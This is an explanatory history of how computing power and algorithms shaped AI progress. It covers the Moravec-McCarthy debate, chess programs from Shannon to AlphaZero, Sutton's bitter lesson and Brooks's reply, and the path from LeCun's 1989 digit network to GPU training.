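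These objections reflected a view of what AI research is for. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for an encyclopaedia, McCarthy (1978) described the scientific side of AI as discovering which "intellectual mechanisms" different problems require. Such discoveries can take a long time even when they need no equipment. In *AI will be simple*, a recorded talk, McCarthy noted that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole invented 150 years later. He said that if AI took 200 years, the hardest part of the textbook to write would be explaining why nobody had thought of it at the start.

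McCarthy had not changed his mind by 2007, when he wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match a person at a task, its programmers do not understand how to do the task efficiently.

But McCarthy conceded in 1976 that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because he could believe that a PDP-10 was enough in principle and still agree that researchers would reach AI sooner with a faster computer.

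### What a slow demonstration can show

McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own numbers. If human vision performs a thousand operations on each picture, and a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds per operation, the PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy expected the newer KL-10 to take 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. "You have already used several times that amount of computer time," he told Moravec. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it by leaving the computer running overnight.

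This is a strong argument about finished programs. Given enough memory, a slow computer produces the same answers as a fast one, so lack of speed cannot explain why nobody had a program that could make sense of a single photograph even when left to run overnight. Moravec knew roughly what the first few layers of the visual system do, but neither he nor anyone else could have listed the thousand operations.

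Finding such a list, however, takes many runs. In his revised essay, Moravec explained that his cart's program needed several minutes for each picture, and that he often had to run it on tens of pictures, which took hours, before he could judge a change. Many of his ideas for improving the program would have made it ten or a hundred times slower, so a typical run would have taken days or weeks. At McCarthy's nine hours a picture, testing one version of a program on thirty pictures would take eleven days, and testing a thousand versions would take thirty years. A machine a million times as fast as the PDP-10 would test all thousand in 80 minutes.

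Moravec eventually gave a slow demonstration. His *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) reports that by 1980 the cart could find its way through an obstacle course, taking five hours to cover 30 metres. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he used slow results as evidence. Programs running at 10 MIPS could find objects in a cluttered scene in about an hour, so he inferred that 10,000 MIPS would be enough for practical use. He had no such evidence for harder tasks, because "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small". Memory was already a problem in 1976. The PDP-10's main memory held 9.4 million bits, and a single million-point picture at 8 bits a point would have filled most of it.

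People also lose patience with a program when they don't know whether it will ever finish. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS it would have needed almost five years, and few people would have let it run that long on the chance of a proof.

The difference between the computing needed to run a program and the computing needed to find it is greatest when the program learns. SmolLM2-135M, the small language model close in size to Turing's storage estimate, needs about 2.7 × 10⁸ operations per token. If each operation took one instruction, a PDP-10 could have produced a token every four and a half minutes, with the model stored on disk because it is more than a hundred times too big for the main memory. Overnight it would have written a paragraph of grammatical English,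 which no program of 1976 could do on an open subject. So McCarthy was right that the computers of his day could have done far more with a better program. But Hugging Face produced this program by training, which would have taken a PDP-10 about fifty million years, and nobody has found a way to write an equivalent by hand.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI researchers saw little of the improvement in computers while Moravec and McCarthy held these views. Moravec estimated in 1998 that computers had become a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS. The laboratories' machines became cheaper instead of faster. The table combines his account with the prices he gave in *Power and Presence* (1998).

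| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | "a good fraction of a MIPS" |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The first row is the least certain, because Moravec elsewhere described researchers of the mid-1960s using supercomputers that cost $10 million. "A good fraction of a MIPS" is also consistent with some growth before 1970, but the later rows show a plateau.

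Moravec blamed AI researchers' shortage of computing power mainly on a lack of money. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American government paid for AI research in case it suddenly succeeded. Funding fell around 1970, and when it recovered in the 1980s, many more research groups had to share it. Faster computers were on sale throughout. The largest scientific machines of the late 1970s were about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10, but they cost around $10 million, and weapons laboratories and codebreakers bought most of them. Moravec also blamed, to a lesser extent, McCarthy and others who taught generations of students that they didn't need more computing power.

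From 1990 the price of a researcher's computer stopped falling and its speed began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs that read print, recognised speech and steered vehicles across country soon followed, and Moravec took this as proof that a lack of computing power had been holding such programs back. The timing fits his view, but other things also changed. The speech program Sphinx II, for example, learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers, so it depended on data as well as speed.

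The economist Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, questioned Moravec's argument when the paper came out. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and vision because these fields obviously needed fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and Moravec had given no evidence that faster machines would help there. Hanson also asked whether, if speed was so important, the field should fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

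Moravec answered with a simple model. A thousand researchers each have $100,000 a year to spend on computing, the price of computing halves every year, and their hardware becomes powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million a year each would have the same power by year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time, since many advances depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This position is more moderate than his 1976 one, because it makes progress depend on the number of people trying things as well as on the speed of their machines. He still thought that computing power determined how fast AI progressed under the conditions of the time.

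### Testing Moravec's forecasts

In 1976 Moravec predicted that in about ten years a million dollars would buy as much computing power as a human brain has. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors went into cars and washing machines, and another tenfold in the five years after that. On this forecast, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s by 1986, or about 10¹² instructions a second.

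It actually bought about a hundred Sun-3 workstations, with a total of 100 MIPS, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10,000. Even the thousand machines he thought he could buy in 1976 were not available at that price until about 1990, although the later machines came with screens and disks that his did not. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had just linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. That is 1.7 × 10¹² operations a second for each million dollars, so hardware reached his target no more than eighteen years late.

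By then he had raised the target a hundredfold. In the 1970s he had asked for 10¹² operations a second, in the mid-1980s for 10¹³, and in the 1990s for 10¹⁴, or 100 million MIPS. The last figure starts from the retina, which reports on a million points ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes

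1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

Moravec multiplied this by 100,000 because the brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If he had compared neuron counts instead, using the figures in the same paper (100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain), he would have multiplied by only 1,000 and arrived back at 10¹². He preferred volume because neurons in the brain are usually much larger than those in the retina, and presumably do more. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend heavily on one assumption. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, counted signals between groups of neurons and got 10¹⁶.

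Moravec also tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose chess calculations he put at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. He called it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

Moravec also pushed back his dates. In 1976 he predicted ten years, by the end of the decade he predicted twenty, and in the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer with enough power by 2020 or 2030. He changed his forecast partly because he had given up hope that anyone would pay for an AI project on the scale of the Moon landings. In his 1998 paper, he forecast that machines with 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

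That forecast has turned out well, at least for arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, has a peak speed of about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second on 32-bit numbers and about twice that on 16-bit numbers. The general-purpose processor in the same computer is a few hundred times slower, so the forecast holds only for work that a program can split into many identical calculations, which is the kind of work neural networks need.

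Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure much earlier. IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 2008, ten times what he had specified, but nobody had a program that would make it think. Its owners used it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. Moravec had expected supercomputers to be used for other work, since he saw no reason to tie up such an expensive machine to imitate one person.

A computer running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, with enough memory, could generate about 120 tokens a second from Llama 3.1 405B, the model that passed for human about half the time in Jones and Bergen's test. That is faster than most people read, so Moravec's figure was a fair guess at the power needed to run a machine that can hold a conversation. Training Llama on the same computer would take 12,000 years. Moravec foresaw that large computers would do the training and smaller ones would use the results.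 He suggested that the large ones might be 1,000 times as powerful, but at that speed the training would still take twelve years. Meta trained the model on about 16,000 H100 chips, which together had roughly 160,000 times the power of the computer Moravec thought would match a brain.

A single H100 is also close to a billion times as fast as a 1 MIPS computer, which was McCarthy's extreme case. The systems that now hold conversations on such chips are neural networks trained on trillions of words, and McCarthy's laboratory had nothing like them. His warning that the ideas of 1976 might not be enough therefore looks sound, although the success of a new method does not prove that the old ones would have failed.

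Moravec's forecasts for robots were less accurate. In 2000 he predicted that by 2010 "universal robots" with 5,000 MIPS, which he equated with about the brainpower of a lizard, might be able to do almost any simple chore. Ordinary desktop computers passed 5,000 MIPS around 2003, but no such robot was on sale in 2010. Either such a robot needs far more computing power than Moravec thought, or engineers had enough computing power but still did not know what program to write.

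## Chess and the claim that general methods with more compute win

For chess, unlike household chores, researchers knew roughly what program to write almost fifty years before a computer beat the world champion. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described a design that most strong programs still use in some form. Chess also has a numerical rating system, so researchers can measure how much of the later progress came from faster computers and how much from better programs.

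### Shannon's design

Shannon's program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a fixed depth, and scores the positions it reaches. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each weak pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth of a point. The score is White's total minus Black's, so a higher score is better for White and worse for Black.

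The program works backwards from these scores. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first move.

The difficulty is the number of positions. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly 1,000 positions, and three moves by each side lead to 10⁹. Even at a millionth of a second per position, a speed Shannon called "very optimistic", the program would need more than 16 minutes to choose a move. Looking one more move ahead for each side would take eleven and a half days. Perfect play would require following about 10¹²⁰ lines to the end of the game, which would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. Memory was a much smaller problem. Shannon needed only about 3,000 bits for positions and intermediate results, and the Manchester computer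 had 165,000.

Shannon considered this method wasteful. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and one of them chose a move after considering just 44 positions. Shannon therefore proposed a selective program that would follow checks, captures and threats many moves ahead and ignore most other moves. It would also score a position only when no exchange was in progress, because a program that stops halfway through a trade of queens will count one side as a queen ahead.

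### Pruning and depth

In the 1950s, several researchers, including McCarthy, discovered a shortcut that is not in Shannon's paper and is now called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program in Shannon's example has already calculated that White's first move guarantees +1. It then scores one reply to the second move and gets −7. Black can hold White to −7 or less, so the second move cannot be better than the first, and the program can skip the other two replies. If the first reply it scores to the third move also rules that move out, the program scores five positions instead of nine and still chooses the same move.

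The saving grows with depth. Three moves by each side make six half-moves, and with 30 choices at each one a full search scores 30⁶ positions, or 729 million. With pruning, the smallest possible number is

2 × √(30⁶) − 1 = 53,999

At Shannon's speed, that takes about a twentieth of a second. To do this well, the program has to try the best move first every time. In that best case, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 5.5, the square root of 30, instead of by 30. The best move isn't known in advance, but a quick, shallow search gives a good guess.

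Selective programs remained the most popular until the 1970s. By then, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, computers were fast enough and search methods efficient enough for programs that examined every move to overtake them.

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much a chess program improved when it searched deeper. In the late 1970s he had copies of his program Belle play twenty-game matches, with one copy searching a half-move deeper than the other. The copy that searched four half-moves beat the one that searched three by 16 points to 4, a difference of about 240 points on the Elo rating scale used in chess. On that scale, a player with a 200-point lead should score about 76 percent, and one with a 400-point lead about 91 percent. The gains from deeper search shrank at higher ratings. Thompson later recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that a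 program searching twelve or thirteen half-moves would be good enough to compete for the world title.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue searched to about that depth in 1997. Its designers had started at Carnegie Mellon University, where they built Deep Thought. In 1988 Deep Thought, which examined about 700,000 positions a second, became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. At IBM the designers planned to build a machine with 1,000 chess chips by 1992, but this was too much work for a team of three.

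The machine that played Kasparov in May 1997 had 480 chips, spread over 30 linked computers. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives each chip's speed as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together the chips could have examined about a billion positions a second, but they averaged about 200 million. Alpha-beta pruning is hard to divide among processors because which positions one processor can skip depends on what the others have found.

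Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, a typical time for one move. Without pruning, that would have been enough to search about seven half-moves ahead. Deep Blue usually searched about twelve half-moves ahead, and went further along forcing lines, as Shannon had recommended.

Deep Blue's scoring contained far more human knowledge than Shannon's formula. Its chips could recognise about 8,000 features of a position. The designers tried to include every scoring rule they could find in chess books and add rules for every known weakness of chess programs. They also changed the weights of some features between games of the match. Hsu, who designed the chip, described its speed as important but "secondary".

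Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records this as the first time a computer beat a reigning world champion in a match under standard time limits. The match alone cannot show how much of the win was due to the chips' speed and how much to the program. Later experimenters separated the two effects by running modern programs at old speeds and old programs at modern speeds.

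### A modern program at the speed of 1994

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016. To simulate older computers, he limited the number of positions it could examine, had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs, and worked out which processors would have reached each speed.

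At the speed of a 2019 computer, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2,850, which Hippke took as Kasparov's level. Intel's 100 MHz 486 processor, released in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. So with a program from 2016, an affordable desktop computer could have matched Kasparov in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. In practice, chess programs reached that level on personal computers only around 2006, so better software would have brought the date forward by about twelve years.

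The 1994 date is approximate, and the mid-1990s is a safer answer. Hippke estimated that his dates could be off by up to two years, and some of his assumptions favour the old machine. His test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which he acknowledged was almost unheard of on a 486. Older processors also examine only about half as many positions per instruction as newer ones. The program's rating comes mainly from games against other programs, while Kasparov's comes from games against people.

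The $10 million scientific computers of the late 1970s already ran at about 70 MIPS. If a version of Stockfish could have fit in their memory, they might have played at Kasparov's level twenty years before Deep Blue. McCarthy was therefore probably right that the computers of his day were fast enough for chess.

But Stockfish's developers needed much faster computers to find out how to program it. They test each proposed change in thousands, often tens of thousands, of short games on computers that volunteers lend them. A test of 30,000 half-minute games would take one core of a modern processor about ten days. A Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 about 240 times more slowly, so the same test would have taken it nearly seven years. Slow computers also held up Moravec's tests of his cart.

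### Old programs on new computers

The opposite experiment runs an old chess program on a modern machine. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing version. He wanted to know how much of the improvement in chess software came from adapting it to bigger computers, since such changes would have helped little on a small one.

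Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared Stockfish 13 (2021) with Stockfish 3 (2013) and with Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s. The saving in the table is how much less compute Stockfish 13 needed to play as well as the older program.

| Programs compared | Hardware gain over the period | Saving from newer software | Part of the rating gap that new hardware closed |
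|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 8 times | about 30 times | 30 to 50 percent |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | about 200 times | about 800 times | 23 percent |

Rebel's rating was 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium, and Stockfish 13's was 3,630 on a modern computer, a gap of 1,215 points. When both programs ran on the modern computer, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. Hippke calculated from this that the faster computer had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, or 23 percent of the gap. He credited the other 77 percent to software.

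Those percentages depend heavily on the method. Rebel gained little from the faster computer because each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the one before. If we count doublings instead of rating points, hardware improved by between seven and eight doublings and software by between nine and ten, so software's share is only a little over half. Hippke warned that no fixed percentage was a good answer. His games were also very short, and he based one of the comparisons between the two versions of Stockfish on only ten games.

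Other studies give hardware more credit. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) examined six areas of computing, including chess, and found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. That gives software between a third and a half of the total. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) covers chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and finds that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement. Because programs improved during the same years, this estimate may include some gains that came from software. The 2022 study also found that steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power, which fits what Thompson saw with Belle.

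### AlphaZero

Shannon thought the main weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a second program that would change the weights in the scoring formula and keep the ones that won most often, but he did not think the known ways of doing this were practical.

In 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games and no scoring formula. From the results of 44 million games, its neural network learned to score positions and pick out moves worth examining. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, the program in Hippke's first test, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, Grace puts its 2017 rating at just below 3,500.

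AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second in that match, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, although it did much more calculation on each one. Its training before the match took more computation than the match itself. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips for about nine hours to generate the practice games, which comes to about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations if the chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed. At one instruction per operation, the 486 that could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level would have needed more than half a million years to do the same work.

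Even after training, neural networks also suit old computers less well than hand-written programs do. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a public program modelled on AlphaZero, could reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 played as well with half the compute. On modern computers, the network improves play enough to justify the extra computation. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and removed the hand-written scoring formula three years later. Some of Stockfish 13's advantage over Rebel therefore comes from training on modern computers, although Hippke counts the whole advantage as a software improvement.

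### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks the history of chess is typical of AI. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that seventy years of AI research show a large advantage for "general methods that leverage computation". He meant search and learning, which keep improving as they get more compute.

He described the same pattern in four fields. Most chess researchers of the 1990s tried to use human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat Kasparov. Search worked poorly in Go for another twenty years because a player has about 250 legal moves each turn and nobody could write a good formula for scoring positions. Programs that learned by playing themselves then overcame both problems. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat programs with built-in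 knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in a 1970s contest. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, then replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for.

Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing. A research project lasts a few years, during which its computers hardly change, so adding human knowledge seems the only way to improve the program. This works at first and satisfies the researcher, but the program soon stops improving. Meanwhile, computers become far more powerful, and somebody with a simpler method that can use the extra power builds a better one. Moravec had also told researchers in 1976 to stop economising on computation, but Sutton was more specific about which methods would benefit from more of it.

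Chess mostly supports Sutton's claim that general methods with more compute win. Programs that picked out promising moves, as a human master does, lost to programs that searched every move. Later, a network that learned from games to score positions replaced handwritten scoring formulas. Deep Blue is a less convincing example because people chose the 8,000 features it used to evaluate positions. Sutton also chose his four fields after the results were known. More compute does not make every method work, as AI researchers found in the 1960s when they got faster computers.

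In Hippke's tests, newer software was worth factors of about 30 and 800. Hippke took Sutton to mean that clever algorithms are worth a factor of two or less, which these results would rule out, but Sutton gives no such figure.

### Brooks's reply

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people were still putting their knowledge into AI systems, but had moved it to places where Sutton did not count it.

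One such place is the structure of the network. People designed the successful image-labelling networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and Brooks thought that making a network learn this would take many times more computation in training. Another such place is the data. He mentioned a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. No person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. The network could not reliably identify the sign's colour, since the colour that a camera records changes with the light. Someone could collect and label enough pictures to teach it, but Brooks considered that "just as much building knowledge in" as programming the rule directly.

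Brooks's third example was hardware. He pointed out that chips were no longer improving at their old rate, and that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts while a human brain uses 20. Engineers were responding by designing special chips for neural networks, which also takes human ingenuity. He wanted researchers to count everything a method requires, including the people, the electricity and the data.

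Deep Blue fits this description well, with its special chips and hand-tuned weights. AlphaZero fits it in part. Its designers put in no chess knowledge beyond the rules, but they chose the network's shape and search method and ran it on chips that Google had designed for neural networks. The reruns also support Brooks, because they show that human work on software was worth at least as much as 25 years of faster hardware.

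This does not refute Sutton's argument, because he was objecting to building in human knowledge of the task itself. A good part of Stockfish's improvement comes from better rules for deciding which lines to cut short. These rules contain little knowledge of chess, and programmers can use many of them in other games. Faster computers also let developers test more of them. The reruns measure how much the software improved, but not how much of that improvement came from chess knowledge rather than better general search methods, so they do not settle the disagreement between Sutton and Brooks.

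Brooks was only partly right about cost. Training the largest systems did become too expensive for universities, as he said. He also thought this way of making progress was unsustainable, but companies have kept paying for much larger training runs since 2019.

### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many people have cited Sutton's essay as a reason to build ever larger language models, but Sutton does not entirely agree. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview for Patel's podcast, he said that language models clearly use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expected them to reach the limits of that text and then lose to systems that learn from experience, by trying things and seeing what happens. If so, language models would be another example of the approach he had warned against.

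As a compromise, Patel suggested starting with a language model and then having it learn from experience. He pointed out that models trained partly in this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn how the physical world behaves. He agreed that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this may be because researchers become attached to that knowledge.

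The history of Go is his best evidence. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from human games before it played against itself. A later version that used no human games beat it 100 to 0. But a Go program can play millions of games inside a computer and always find out who won. A system learning to run a business, for instance, gets far fewer attempts and may wait years for results, so human text is a much more valuable starting point there. The leading AI systems of 2026 still learn from human text first and then use reinforcement learning, as Patel proposed.

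When Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply after machines reach human-level intelligence, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it had held for seventy years but need not hold for the next seventy.

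## Image recognition: a 1989 method that succeeded in 2012

Sutton saw general methods win in four fields as computing grew cheaper. One was computer vision, where the winning method was already old. In 1989 Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist at Bell Labs, trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits. In 2012 a much larger network of the same kind won the leading image recognition contest. One researcher has since retrained LeCun's network with modern techniques, and others have measured how much new chips sped up old techniques. Their results show roughly what was missing during those twenty-three years.

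### How a convolutional network learns

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. In a convolutional network, a neuron in the first layer takes its inputs from a small patch of the picture, such as 5 by 5 pixels. The network applies the same 25 weights, which together form a filter, to every patch, so a filter that responds to vertical strokes can detect them anywhere in the picture.

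*Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) describes two kinds of stage that usually alternate. A convolution stage slides several filters across the picture and records where each one responds. A pooling stage shrinks these records, often by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so that a stroke being a pixel out of place matters less. Later filters combine strokes into larger shapes, and the last layer produces a score for each possible answer.

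The weights start as random numbers, and the program corrects them by backpropagation, which works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Suppose a chain of two neurons has an input of 2 and weights of 3 and 0.5, and each neuron simply passes on its total. The output is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 4. The second weight multiplies a signal of 2 × 3 = 6, so a small increase in that weight raises the output by 6 times as much. The same increase in the first weight raises the output by only 2 × 0.5 = 1 times as much. To find the effect on the squared error, the program multiplies the 6 and the 1 by twice the shortfall of 2, which gives 24 and 4. If it then raises each weight by a hundredth of its figure, the weights become 3.04 and 0.74, the output rises to about 4.5 and the squared error falls to about 0.25.

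A real network repeats this with thousands or millions of weights over many pictures. Working backwards saves much calculation because the program can use the figures for one layer as most of the working for the layer before it. A single backward pass therefore gives the correction for every weight. Without it, the program would have to change each weight slightly and run the network again each time, which would take 9,760 runs per picture for LeCun's 1989 network.

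### Dating the parts

Researchers had published most of these ideas well before 1989. The dates in the table come mainly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). His laboratory took part in this history and he disputes how others have assigned credit, but this section is concerned mainly with the dates.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Frank Rosenblatt invents the perceptron, in which only the last layer of weights learns |
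| 1969 | Kunihiko Fukushima uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their total if it is positive and zero if it is not |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa publishes backpropagation as a general method of calculation |
| 1979 | Fukushima designs a network that alternates convolution with shrinking stages |
| 1982 | Paul Werbos proposes training neural networks by backpropagation |
| 1985 | David Rumelhart and colleagues show that backpropagation can teach the inner layers something useful |
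| 1987 | Alex Waibel combines convolution with backpropagation to recognise speech |
| 1989 | LeCun and colleagues do the same for handwritten digits |

Engineers in control theory had used a forerunner of backpropagation as early as 1960, but the method took about 25 years to become a standard way of training neural networks. LeCun attributes part of this delay to slow hardware. Multiplication was slow, so until the 1980s most researchers used neurons that were either on or off, which need only addition. Backpropagation doesn't work with such neurons, because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the output. He argues that neurons with graded outputs became practical when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions a second.

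### The 1989 network, retrained in 2022

LeCun's digit reader had about 1,000 neurons. Training it took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, with 23 passes through 7,291 images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. The trained network misread 5.0 percent of about 2,000 digits that were not in the training set.

That was little computation even for the time. The network needs about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions per image, and training triples this, so the whole run took about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Sun rated the workstation at around 10 MIPS. The 1 MIPS PDP-10 that Moravec complained about in 1976 could have trained the same network in about a month. Its owners would have needed the method, several thousand labelled digits and a month of the million-dollar machine's time for each attempt. As with chess, this supports McCarthy's view of the old machines.

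In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt the network to see what thirty-three years of research had added. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection. His MacBook Air laptop trained the network in about 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the Sun workstation. The error rate was 4.1 percent, slightly lower than in 1989, perhaps because the digits were different. He then changed the method one step at a time.

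| Method | Training images | Error on new digits (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 7,291 | 4.1 |
| With a modern way of measuring the error | 7,291 | 4.4 |
| And a modern rule for adjusting the weights | 7,291 | 3.6 |
| And random shifts of the images by up to a pixel | 7,291 | 2.2 |
| And dropout and ReLUs | 7,291 | 1.6 |
| 1989 method with more data | 50,000 | 2.7 |
| All the changes with more data | 50,000 | 1.25 |

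Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any few of them. Without a measure like this, a network tends to memorise its training images instead of learning what digits look like. Karpathy's network memorised its images after the first change, getting every one of them right but doing no better on new ones. Switching to ReLUs alone made little difference, so he credited dropout with most of the last improvement.

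Together the modern techniques cut the error by about 60 percent without making the network any larger or slower to run, but they made training almost four times as long, which in 1989 would have meant nearly twelve days. More data also helped, even with the old method, but it required more compute. Karpathy went through the 50,000 images 100 times, thirty times as many presentations as in the original run, which would have taken the Sun workstation about three months.

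Karpathy judged every change on the same 2,000 or so test digits, which makes the improvements look slightly better than they are. The gap between 1.6 and 1.25 percent is only about seven digits. Better ideas would still have helped in 1989, but Karpathy quickly ran out of ones that worked at this size. A miniature transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, did worse than the convolutional network, and several other recent techniques mainly help keep much larger networks stable during training. He concluded that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer.

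None of Karpathy's changes would have made LeCun's network recognise a dog in a photograph. Recognising digits is an easy task with only ten possible answers, and a network of 9,760 weights has little capacity to learn anything harder. In chess, by contrast, a modern program could have brought a 1994 desktop computer up to Kasparov's level.

### Graphics chips

By the late 1990s, according to LeCun, his team's convolutional networks were reading between 10 and 20 percent of all cheques in the United States. Yet by then most machine learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks. A typical workstation managed about 10 million FLOP per second, and training even a simple digit reader could take weeks. Large labelled collections existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech. Researchers also had to write their own software, and few institutions shared theirs.

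The chips that removed the speed problem were developed for video games. A graphics processing unit (GPU) calculates the colours of many points on a screen at once, using hundreds of small processors that carry out the same instructions on different numbers. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few powerful cores and uses much of its space for storing data and controlling the order of instructions. GPUs suit the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks, but at first programmers had to write their calculations as drawing instructions. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs for GPUs.

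In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) compared a 240-core GPU with a dual-core CPU. The GPU trained networks 12 to 72 times as fast, with the largest speedups for the largest networks. It ran a million examples through a network of 45 million parameters in 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day. With the GPU, the researchers could train a network of about 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks. Earlier networks of this type had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. The study's networks were not convolutional and learned from unlabelled images, so the results showed that large networks had become practical to train, but not that they would be good at naming objects.

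A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the same model of GPU with a deliberately old-fashioned method, plain backpropagation without convolution. Many researchers then thought that plain backpropagation could not train a network with many layers. Each layer multiplies the correction it passes back, and if those multiplications keep shrinking it, almost nothing reaches the first layers. The usual remedy was to train the layers one at a time beforehand. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that deep networks might just need more training, which would have taken weeks or months on a CPU.

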